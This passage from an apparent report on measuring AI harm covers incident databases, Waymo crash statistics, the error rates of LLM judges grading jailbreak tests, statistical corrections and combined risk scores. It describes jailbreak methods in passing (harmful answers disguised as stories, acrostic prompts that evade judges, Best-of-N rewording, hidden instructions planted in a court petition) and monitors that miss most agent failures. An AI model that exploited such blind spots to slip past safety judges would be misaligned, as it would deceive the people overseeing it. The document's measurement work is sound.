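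Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named people had made 84% of all submissions to the public AI Incident Database, an average of 40 each. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what these people read and in which languages.

### Driverless cars

Researchers can estimate how often incidents happen when companies must report them and it is known how much the system is used, as with some driverless cars. Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, also publishes the number of miles its cars drive without a human driver.

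*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used both sources to calculate a crash rate for July 2021 to December 2024. The researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, started with 1,692 crash records from all companies. They removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents, then excluded private roads, manual driving and events that weren't really crashes, which left 736 with usable descriptions. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 159 crashes met that test, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car without a driver.

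Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles of driving. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

The study provides little evidence about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but at the human rate only about 1.1 would be expected in 50 million miles. Even if its cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, there would be about a one in three chance of seeing none. The study also can't provide a rate for other companies, because they must report crashes but not mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) says that inconsistent reporting leaves no common standard for judging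 companies' safety claims.

Even with good data, people disagree about which human drivers to compare Waymo with. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271.3 million miles to June 2026. For San Francisco, it puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adjusts its figure for unreported crashes, but that explains a factor of only about 1.5 in a roughly fivefold gap. Most of the gap must come from other choices, such as giving more weight to the busy districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo still had far fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than either human benchmark, with 90% fewer by its own figures and 76% fewer by those of Teoh and colleagues.

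The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* reports that the safety researcher Phil Koopman would prefer a comparison with a "careful and competent" driver. Waymo replies that the average driver is the right standard for measuring how its service changes today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Comparing Waymo only with newer human-driven cars, at least, makes little difference to the result. According to the industry group NetChoice, the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of modern cars with automatic braking and lane-keeping.

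In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars were empty when they crashed, so fewer people were at risk of injury. This lowers the rate of injury crashes even if the cars drive no better, but it can't explain the lower rate for crashes of all kinds.

In January 2026, Zipper's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* argued that nobody yet knew whether they were. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Waymo does better on a wide range of measures. One of Zipper's experts had complained that they had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis, and the IIHS study has since partly provided one. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver is now strong, but it covers only one company in a few cities with little snow.

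### Harms that nobody thought to measure

Incident reports can cover problems that don't involve a crash, which a crash rate leaves out. Atherton's list includes a Waymo car that reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and another that drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes 13 cases in which Waymo cars entered closed construction zones on freeways. Nobody crashed or got hurt, but these cases led Waymo to recall 3,871 vehicles. In Atlanta, residents complained about empty Waymo cars that kept circling their cul-de-sac.

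Other incidents on Atherton's list would have been just as hard to predict, and few people designing a safety test would have started with them. Scammers reportedly used AI-generated pictures of missing dogs to charge the owners for veterinary treatment. Someone hid instructions in a Brazilian court petition to manipulate the court's AI system. In South Korea, an apparently AI-generated picture misled officials searching for an escaped wolf.

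For this purpose, the missing exposure data matters much less, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a harm is possible. A developer can then write a test for it or train a classifier to recognise it. Measuring its frequency usually requires other evidence, such as a provider's logs or a survey. Mengesha and colleagues recommend those sources for harms too private for people to report, and for harms, such as sexual deepfakes, too widespread to count one by one.

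## How far can an automated flag or grade be trusted?

A classifier trained after an incident will miss some repeats of it and flag some harmless messages. How much these errors matter depends on how people use the output. To estimate the harm, people need to know the signal's sensitivity and specificity on similar material. Most recent measurements are of LLM judges that grade jailbreak tests, and the results range from very good to little better than chance.

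### What studies have measured

The judge in a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, often makes mistakes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first stated plainly and then placed inside known jailbreaks. The judge, a group of language models, graded the replies in stages. It checked for a refusal, decoded any disguised text, and gave each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treated the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gave. In nine of the eleven categories of harm, a 2 on either scale made the reply a violation.

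The team measured the judge's errors against human labels on 859 replies. The judge missed 16.4% of the hazardous replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones (sensitivity 83.6%, specificity 62.1%). The team had tuned it to miss few hazardous replies, accepting more false alarms. They had also used these labels to choose the judge from several candidates, so its error rates on new replies of the same kind are probably somewhat higher.

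Some judges do far better on other material. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies, one of 400 and one of 330. Five of the six rely on a general language model, and Mu used the same model for all five, so differences among them come from the grading method. The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks. JADES's developers built the first set, which may have helped it there, but it also came first on the second set, which a rival judge's developers built.

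A judge's agreement with humans can be high even when many of its flags are wrong. Only 73 of the 330 attacks in the second set had succeeded, so a judge that called every attack a failure would have agreed with the humans 77.9% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, another of the six, agreed with them 85.5% of the time. Mu's figures imply that this judge flagged 85 replies, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 successful attacks.

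Bin Safi (2026) reports a more extreme case in *The Missing Compliance Class*. Eight graders sorted the same 900 replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The reference grader counted 128 compliant replies and Claude Opus 5 counted 179, but Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough for researchers to run on their own hardware, counted none. Llama still agreed with the reference grader on 78.0% of replies, because most were plain refusals. A team using Llama to test a defence would have concluded that the defence never failed.

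Small graders from four developers tended to call a harmful answer evasive when it was written as a story or a piece of history, which is how several jailbreaks disguise it. The reference grader isn't ground truth either. In a small sample, the compliance rate was about 28% according to human annotators and about 15% according to the reference grader on the same replies. Bin Safi suggests publishing how many replies the grader put in each category, a check that needs no human labels. For example, a count of 180 evasions and no compliance is a good reason to read some of the evasions.

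The worst results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels. The researchers attacked four open-weight models and gave human labellers only the replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. The labellers found just 1,437 of these replies, or 22%, to be harmful. They counted partial help and instructions that wouldn't work as harmful, so a stricter standard would have lowered that share further. Four other judges then graded a subset in which half the replies were harmful, and on average did only slightly better than chance.

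The researchers kept only replies that one judge had already flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals, the easiest replies to recognise. Their result therefore applies to the hard cases that remained, and judges may still be useful on ordinary traffic. The audit also can't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the replies it passed.

A judge's mistakes can make some attacks look more successful than they are. In Best-of-N, software tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and keeps the reply that a judge rates as most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 safe replies, producing a false success. In one comparison in the audit, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack but was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false flags.

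Adding judges may not help, because they can make the same mistakes. For some types of request in the audit, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven judges on replies to Chinese prompts. All seven caught fewer unsafe replies when the prompts used acrostics, which hide a message in the first character of each line. No judge was best at both catching unsafe replies and leaving safe ones unflagged. Models produced the study's reference labels, and experts checked samples of them.

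### Correcting a rate for known errors

A judge that makes many mistakes can still give a good estimate of how common something is, provided that somebody has measured how often it makes them. The correction starts from the same formula as the estimates of distress in ChatGPT, where *m* is the measured share, *p* the true share, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity:

m = s · p + (1 − c) · (1 − p)

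Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives:

m = (1 − c) + p · (s + c − 1)

Solving for *p* gives the true share:

p = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, after two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. With the MLCommons error rates, *s* is 0.836 and *c* is 0.621. If the judge flags 45% of replies, the true share is 0.071 / 0.457, or about 16%. The same result in a table, for 1,000 replies:

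| | Truly hazardous | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 130 | 320 | 450 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 525 | 550 |
| Total | 155 | 845 | 1,000 |

The formula requires both error rates to be conditional on the true label. The MLCommons rates are, because 16.4% is a share of the truly hazardous replies and 37.9% is a share of the truly safe ones. Some studies instead report the share of *flags* that are wrong. Misreading 37.9% as that share would imply that 62.1% of the flags are right and put the true share of hazardous replies at 0.45 × 0.621 / 0.836, or about 33%, which is double the formula's estimate.

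Correcting for a model's errors can change a result a great deal. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes a language model that searched 2,977 UK police incident logs for signs of vulnerability and found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of them. The estimate fell to 5.0% after people reviewed 250 passages and the researchers adjusted for the errors they found. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that looks for authoritarian leanings in language models, reports most rates from free-form answers only after correcting them for misclassification with a method equivalent to Rogan–Gladen.

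The correction can also show that the error rates don't fit the data. On a human-labelled set, the MLCommons judge flagged 37.9% of safe replies and 83.6% of hazardous ones. At those rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any large collection, but in the full benchmark it flagged only 11.08% of replies to plain requests and 18.65% of replies to jailbreaks. The formula then gives true hazardous shares of −59% and −42%, which are impossible. The judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe replies in the full benchmark than in the human-labelled set.

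The most likely explanation is that the labelled replies were harder to grade. They came from only 15 requests and a different selection of models, and may have included fewer plain refusals. So although the arithmetic in the 45% example is correct, these error rates are not a sound basis for correcting the benchmark's published results.

### How certain the corrected rate is

The error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine this uncertainty with the ordinary sampling error. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

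Var(p) = [ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² · c(1 − c)/n₀ + p² · s(1 − s)/n₁ ] / (s + c − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of replies that the judge graded, n₀ is the number of replies that people labelled safe, and n₁ is the number they labelled hazardous. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval slightly for small samples.

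An automated judge can easily grade many replies, so *n* can be large enough to make the first term almost disappear. The other two terms depend only on how many replies people have labelled. If the 859 MLCommons labels were split evenly between safe and hazardous replies, the corrected rate of 16% would have an interval from about 7% to 24%, even with a billion graded replies.

Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations, using a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The usual interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. With this judge and a raw rate of 30%, getting an interval less than ten percentage points wide takes about 200 human labels.

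An organisation could instead use the same number of labels to estimate the rate directly, without a judge. Lee and colleagues found that this would have given a less variable estimate than any of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. On AlpacaEval, which they describe as an easier task, one judge was accurate enough to be worth using. A judge is also worth using when an organisation can reuse its measured error rates many times.

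The Rogan–Gladen correction reuses the error rates measured on the labelled set, so those rates must stay the same in live use. The share of hazardous replies can differ, which helps with rare harms because the labelled set can contain a much larger share of harmful cases than ordinary traffic. The prediction-powered method used to monitor drift lacks this advantage, because its labelled cases must come from the same population as the rest. But if live replies are harder or easier to grade than the labelled ones, as seems to have happened with MLCommons, the Rogan–Gladen correction will be wrong.

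A correct overall rate is also weak evidence that individual flags are correct. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) gives an example in which a language model labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, the same share as the human labels. The model missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and these errors cancelled out in the total. A researcher could use that total, but a platform that suspended users based on the flags would punish many people whose tweets weren't hateful.

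### Comparing systems with a flawed judge

Maple and colleagues accept that their absolute rates are imprecise but argue that the judge is good enough to compare systems. Their benchmark divides each system's rate of unsafe replies by that of a fixed reference system. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", a ratio below 1.5 "Good", one below 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor". Because the same judge grades every system, the comparison should cancel part of any error that all the systems share.

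Shared errors preserve the order of the systems but not the ratios between their rates, because false flags add a similar amount to every rate. Suppose the reference system truly gives unsafe replies 2% of the time and another system 8% of the time. The ratio is 4, so the second system should be graded "Poor". A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% would measure 11.6% and 16.4%, a ratio of 1.4, and the grade would be "Good". Correcting both rates for the judge's errors before dividing them would avoid this misgrading.

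Subtracting rates works better than dividing them in this respect. MLCommons reports how much each system's rate of unsafe replies rises under attack, and the subtraction cancels false flags common to both conditions. The measured difference is still smaller than the true one, by the factor s + c − 1, but its direction is right.

None of this holds if the judge's errors vary between systems, which Maple and colleagues acknowledge is possible. Three of the eight systems appeared safer under attack than without it. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including that the judge failed to interpret disguised replies. If so, its errors differed between the two conditions, and subtracting the rates wouldn't remove them.

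*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that comparing two models with an LLM judge can go badly wrong. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions with known correct answers, and Mistral Large judged their responses. Measured against the correct answers, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (percentage points) | 95% interval |
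|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered estimate, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates more than doubled the mistake. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma than Qwen, with s + c − 1 only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. When this number is zero, the judge flags right and wrong answers equally often, so its grades carry no information. Since the correction divides by this number, a low value magnifies any error in the assumed rates.

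Measuring the judge's errors separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. Even the prediction-powered estimate, though it correctly put Gemma ahead, gave a lead three times the true size. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for every model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when their sum minus one (s + c − 1) is low or differs between models. This value was 0.46 for the MLCommons judge on the labelled set. In Fiedler's mathematics test, where Mistral Large had values of 0.40 and 0.52, the shared correction turned a near tie into a nine-point deficit for Gemma.

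### When the harm is rare

About half the replies in a jailbreak test may be harmful, but hardly any messages in ordinary use are. This makes specificity far more important than sensitivity. Take the 0.15% of weekly users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and suppose that a detector has a sensitivity of 90%. For a million users:

| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
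|---|---|---|
| Users who show signs | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Correct flags | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| False flags | 9,985 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 57% |

A detector that is right about 99% of harmless users is therefore wrong about most of the users it flags. Raising its sensitivity to 100% would add only 150 correct flags and leave the 9,985 false ones. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At that base rate, only about 1% of the people flagged by a test with 99% sensitivity and specificity would have the disease.

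A second check can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. If it kept 90% of the correct flags and discarded 95% of the false ones, the detector with 99% specificity would have 1,215 correct flags and 499 false ones, so 71% would be correct. This assumes that the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Two language models with a shared blind spot would do worse, which is one reason to have people review the flags, if there are few enough to handle.

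Rates are even more fragile than flags when the harm is rare. Suppose a provider believes that its detector has a specificity of 99%, when the true figure is 99.1%. The detector will flag 1.03% of users, and the Rogan–Gladen correction will give:

p = (0.01034 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.0004

The provider would report about 0.04% instead of 0.15%, nearly three-quarters too low. If the true specificity were 98.9%, it would report 0.26%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the specificity, in either direction, makes the estimate almost useless.

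More accurate detectors have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of items break a rule, even a false-flag rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. Measuring that rate to within a fifth of its value would take roughly 96,000 hand-labelled harmless items. Under the formula from Lee and colleagues, at a base rate of 0.15%, correcting the grades of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity gives more than eight times the variance of labelling the same number of random users by hand.

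Checking the flags themselves is much more efficient. The detector with 99% specificity flags 1.13% of users, and about 12% of those flags are right. If people check 1,000 randomly chosen flags, they can measure that 12% to within about two percentage points. Multiplying the share of users flagged by the share of flags that are right, then dividing by the sensitivity, gives a true share between roughly 0.12% and 0.18%. The provider doesn't need to know the specificity, because the checked flags already reflect it.

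The detector's sensitivity is hard to measure because the 150 missed users are hidden among almost 989,000 whom it didn't flag. In practice, sensitivity can be very low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an LLM judge monitoring agents that carried out transactions caught only about 18% to 22% of the failures that mattered. On one dataset it flagged nothing. According to the paper, no correction can scale up a rate of zero, and such a result can't put a limit on the true failure rate without separate human labels.

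### When a test finds nothing

If a reliable check finds no failures, a simple calculation still gives an upper limit. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

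p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about one in 1,000. A chatbot that answers a million requests like those tested each day could therefore fail up to 1,000 times a day and still be consistent with the test. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer would need three million trials without a failure.

Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles without a fatal crash. The upper limit on the expected number of fatal crashes over that distance is three, while human drivers would average about 1.1. The record therefore doesn't rule out a fatal crash rate well over twice that of human drivers.

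The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one prompt are not independent. The rule also assumes that the check detects every failure. If a judge with sensitivity *s* flags nothing in *n* trials, the limit rises to 3/(s · n). For a judge that detects only one failure in five, 3,000 trials with no flags give a limit of one in 200, five times the simple rule's limit of one in 1,000.

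### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

The rule of three treats all prompts that didn't cause a failure as equally safe. Some of them will have come much closer than others. A model might refuse one harmful request every time and give in to another once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to predict what will happen with far more prompts. Their method has four steps:

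1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This is the prompt's elicitation probability.
2. Select the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability *q* to a score, −ln(−ln q), and fit a straight line that relates the scores to the logarithm of the number of prompts.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

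As a simplified example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line holds, it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who ran only the 1,000-prompt test, and sampled one reply to each prompt, would probably not have seen any prompt succeed.

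Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested whether a small sample of prompts could be used to forecast risk in a much larger one. The prompts were requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used Claude models from 2024 and had another model generate the requests. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of settings, including tests with only 100 prompts, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

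If a forecast can be off by a factor of ten, a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. That is precise enough for deciding where to look harder, but not for showing that a risk is just below a threshold. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers sampled complete replies and checked them for keywords. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

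The forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same source as those in use, and that attackers can't adapt to the model's replies. Simulating a deployment with recent conversations would help with the first assumption but not the second. The forecasts also assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data. Jones and colleagues tested it over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas deployed models answer billions of requests. Because the line is based on ten prompts, a different random test set can give a noticeably different forecast.

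A judge's errors could also hide the small differences in probability that the forecast depends on. If a judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe replies, even a safe prompt would appear to produce an unsafe reply about once in 1,000 attempts, which would hide the difference between one in 10,000 and one in a million. Jones and colleagues avoided using a judge in most of their experiments by directly calculating how likely the model was to produce a particular sentence or keyword.

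### When the experts disagree

All of these error rates take somebody's labels as the truth, yet OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Suppose that every reply they judged has a correct label, and that the clinicians make independent mistakes at the same rate. Two clinicians who are each right with probability *a* will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

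Agreement of 71–77% then means each clinician is right about 82–87% of the time. If one clinician's labels served as the ground truth, a perfect judge would appear to be wrong on 13–18% of replies. Some of a judge's apparent errors may therefore be labelling mistakes.

Having several people label each item would help. If each of three clinicians is right 85% of the time, their majority will be right about 94% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. But difficult replies will tend to confuse all three, so the real gain is probably smaller. In one of Mu's two datasets, three people labelled every reply and the majority decided. At MLCommons, nine reviewers labelled the first 40 replies. Their agreement score was 0.88 on the final verdict, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two scales it was based on. A single reviewer labelled each of the remaining 819 replies.

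Labelling mistakes matter most when harm is rare. In the example with 9,985 false flags and 1,350 correct ones, reviewers who wrongly confirmed 5% of the false flags would add about 500 cases, raising the estimated share of users at risk by more than a third.

Experts can also disagree because the instructions leave a case open. Some models, asked how to steal card data, explained how to protect it. Bin Safi had to decide whether that was a refusal or an evasion, and calling it an evasion raised the share of replies that weren't refusals by 8.9 percentage points. That decision and two other changes made after the first round of labelling raised the share from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the share of compliant replies barely changed. The decision depended on how Bin Safi wanted to define "refusal", so more labels or a better judge would not have settled it.

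## What does a combined risk score mean?

Organisations often merge several signals about an AI system into a combined risk score, a single number or grade. Even if each signal were free of error, someone would still have to decide how much each one counts and what to do when one is missing. These decisions can change which system looks most dangerous.

### Weights and missing data

Suppose a company rates three AI systems, A, B and C, from 0 (best) to 10 (worst) on test failures, flags raised in use and reported incidents. Nobody monitors system C or collects reports about it, so the company counts its missing ratings as zero.

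| System | Tests | Usage flags | Incidents | Score with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| C | 6 | none | none | 3.0 | 2.0 |

System A looks riskier than system B if tests count for half of the score, but B looks riskier if tests, flags and incidents count equally. If flags and incidents share the remaining weight evenly, A looks riskier once tests count for more than 37.5%. The company could debate how much weight to give tests without learning anything new about either system.

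C looks safest under both sets of weights because the company knows the least about it. If the company assumed the worst and filled the gaps with 10s, C would score 8.0 with the first set of weights and be the riskiest of the three. If it used only the test result, C would score 6.0 and again be the riskiest. Publishing the range from 3.0 to 8.0 would be better, because it shows that nobody can rank C until it has been monitored.

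### How CORTEX builds a score

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose a much more elaborate score. They sorted more than 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database into 29 kinds of vulnerability, such as leaks of personal data or false outputs, and designed a formula that scores each kind for a given system. The formula has five layers:

1. Likelihood and impact: each vulnerability gets a likelihood from 0 to 5, based on how its number of incidents ranks among the 29 kinds, and an impact from 1 to 5.
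2. Context and governance: C is higher if the system affects children, patients or other vulnerable people, and G is higher if the law or a standard demands more oversight.
3. Technical exposure: T reflects weaknesses such as opaque decisions, drift or openness to attack.
4. Environment and residual risk: E is higher for public or cross-border use, and R for risks that the existing safeguards leave in place.
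5. Simulation: software varies all the inputs at random and records how much the score moves.

The first layer multiplies likelihood L by impact I and converts the product into a number between 0 and 1. The published scores match this version of the formula:

U = 1 − e^(−3 · L · I / 25)

With the default weights, the combined score is:

score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

For a public chatbot, Muhammad and colleagues set C to 0.70, G to 0.75, T to 0.60, E to 0.70 and R to 0.60. When weighted, these five terms add up to 0.438. False outputs have a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3, which makes U 0.763. The score is therefore 0.35 × 0.763 + 0.438, or 0.705, just inside the "High" tier, which runs from 0.70 to 0.84.

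Under this formula, none of the chatbot's 29 vulnerabilities can be rated "Minimal" or "Critical", whatever the evidence. The chatbot's five terms are the same for every vulnerability, so no score can be lower than 0.438, and the "Minimal" tier ends at 0.30. The highest possible score, with likelihood and impact both at 5, is 0.770, and the "Critical" tier starts at 0.85.

The curve makes dangerous combinations count for less, although Muhammad and colleagues say it makes them count for more. Raising the product of likelihood and impact from 0 to 5 adds 0.158 to the score, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.014. The formula is therefore least sensitive to differences among the worst risks, which an organisation most needs to tell apart.

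The likelihoods are also weak because they come from counts of reported incidents, which are not rates of harm. The database contained three incidents of "feedback loop abuse", in which a system's outputs distort the data it learns from, yet the framework gave this vulnerability a likelihood of zero.

More oversight can also raise the score. An organisation with externally audited AI policies gets a G of at least 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the chatbot. This makes sense if strict oversight is a sign of dangerous use. But a manager who saw the score rise after an audit could easily conclude that the audit had increased the risk.

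The simulation in the last layer makes the scores look more certain than they are. For the chatbot, Muhammad and colleagues let likelihood and impact vary by 10% in either direction and the other inputs by a few hundredths. The scores had a standard deviation of only 0.011 to 0.015 because these ranges were narrow. If under-reporting hides nine out of ten incidents of some kind, the true likelihood of such incidents could be far outside the 10% range.

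### Arithmetic on ratings

Likelihood and impact ratings are usually ordinal, which means they rank things without measuring the distance between them. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for scoring AI agents, gives an impact of 1 to an agent that only looks up information, 5 to one that advises a human decision-maker and 10 to one that can write directly to a trading system without confirmation. The third agent is rated worse than the second, but nothing in these descriptions implies that it could do twice as much damage.

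Multiplying ordinal ratings can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose each step on a five-point scale stands for a tenfold increase, in likelihood or in the size of the loss:

| | Likelihood rating | Impact rating | Product of ratings | Relative expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disaster | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Occasional nuisance | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

A combined score can rank a nuisance above a disaster whose expected loss is ten times as large. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, shows that the coloured grids of likelihood and severity used by many organisations can make this kind of error. These grids can do worse than choosing at random when frequent harms tend to be mild and severe harms tend to be rare, as is the case with many AI risks.

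An organisation can avoid the problem by estimating probabilities and losses directly, even roughly. A probability between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 is vague, but multiplying it by a loss gives a meaningful range.

### Counting one problem twice

Adding signals treats each as separate evidence, but signals often overlap. Suppose that most of system B's incident reports come from staff who were following up its usage flags. B's two ratings of 5 then largely describe the same problem, but they carry two-thirds of the weight when all three signals count equally. If the company merged flags and incidents into one rating and weighted it equally with tests, A would score 5.0 and B 4.0, and A would again be the riskier system.

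In CORTEX, Muhammad and colleagues check the AI Incident Database against the MIT AI Incident Tracker and the OECD's monitor, and say that using three sources reduces bias. But the MIT tracker draws on the AI Incident Database, and all three depend largely on the news, so they will tend to miss the same harms.

The five modifiers overlap as well. Diagnosing patients, for example, raises a system's context, governance and environment ratings, which together make up 40% of the score. Someone may have good reasons to give medical use that much weight, but they should choose the weight deliberately.

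Overlapping signals are still useful as evidence that a fault exists. If a test, a classifier and several users all point to the same fault, the organisation can be more confident that it is real, but their agreement doesn't make the fault more severe.

### Averages that hide a severe danger

A system that scores 10 on one signal and 0 on two others averages 3.3, less than B's 4.3. If the 10 means the system helps people make a biological weapon, the average is useless. The formula for expected harm doesn't have this weakness, because it can count a catastrophic loss as millions of times larger than a minor one. On a scale that stops at 10, the worst harm can count only ten times as much as the mildest.

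*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) lets readers see how much averaging matters. Its Systemic Risk Index grades AI models on four dangers named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A higher score means a safer model. The index uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Software rewrites each item in four ways that should preserve the harm, and also places it in a simulated task for an AI agent. Readers can choose to see the average of these five results or the worst.

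Scoring each item by its worst result instead of its average lowered the 18 models' scores by 14 to 37 points and changed some of their rankings. Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model handles each version of an item safely 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will handle all five versions safely only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Its score would fall by 31 points without any special weakness. The average estimates how often a model fails across the five versions, while the worst result is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve by rewording a request.

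Even the worst-case score is an average across items, so one terrible answer among hundreds barely affects it. An organisation that wants a single severe finding to count needs a separate rule, such as placing a system in the top risk tier for any confirmed help with a biological weapon, regardless of its other results.

The index also shows how two systems with nearly identical scores can differ:

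| | xAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 65.4 | 62.8 |
| Cyberattacks | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| Loss of human control | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| Harmful manipulation | 41.4 | 48.1 |
| Overall | 59.6 | 59.3 |

xAI and Z.ai both receive a C+. A bank worried about hacking would probably prefer xAI's models, while a social network worried about manipulation would probably prefer Z.ai's. The overall scores match an equally weighted average of the four categories. Doubling the weight on loss of control would put Z.ai ahead, 60.4 to 59.7.

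Capability is a further choice. A model that is willing to help an attacker but isn't capable enough to be useful may be less dangerous than a brilliant model that rarely agrees. The index therefore has a slider that combines the safety score *s* with a measure of capability *c*:

score = s^(1 − w) · (100 − c)^w

At w = 0 only safety counts, and at w = 1 only capability does. For example, at w = 0 a strong model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 looks safer than a weak model with scores of 60 and 20, by 80 to 60. At w = 0.5 the weak model looks safer, by 69 to 57. Both rankings are reasonable, because the first considers only how a model tends to behave, while the second also considers how much harm it could do.

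### Weights without evidence

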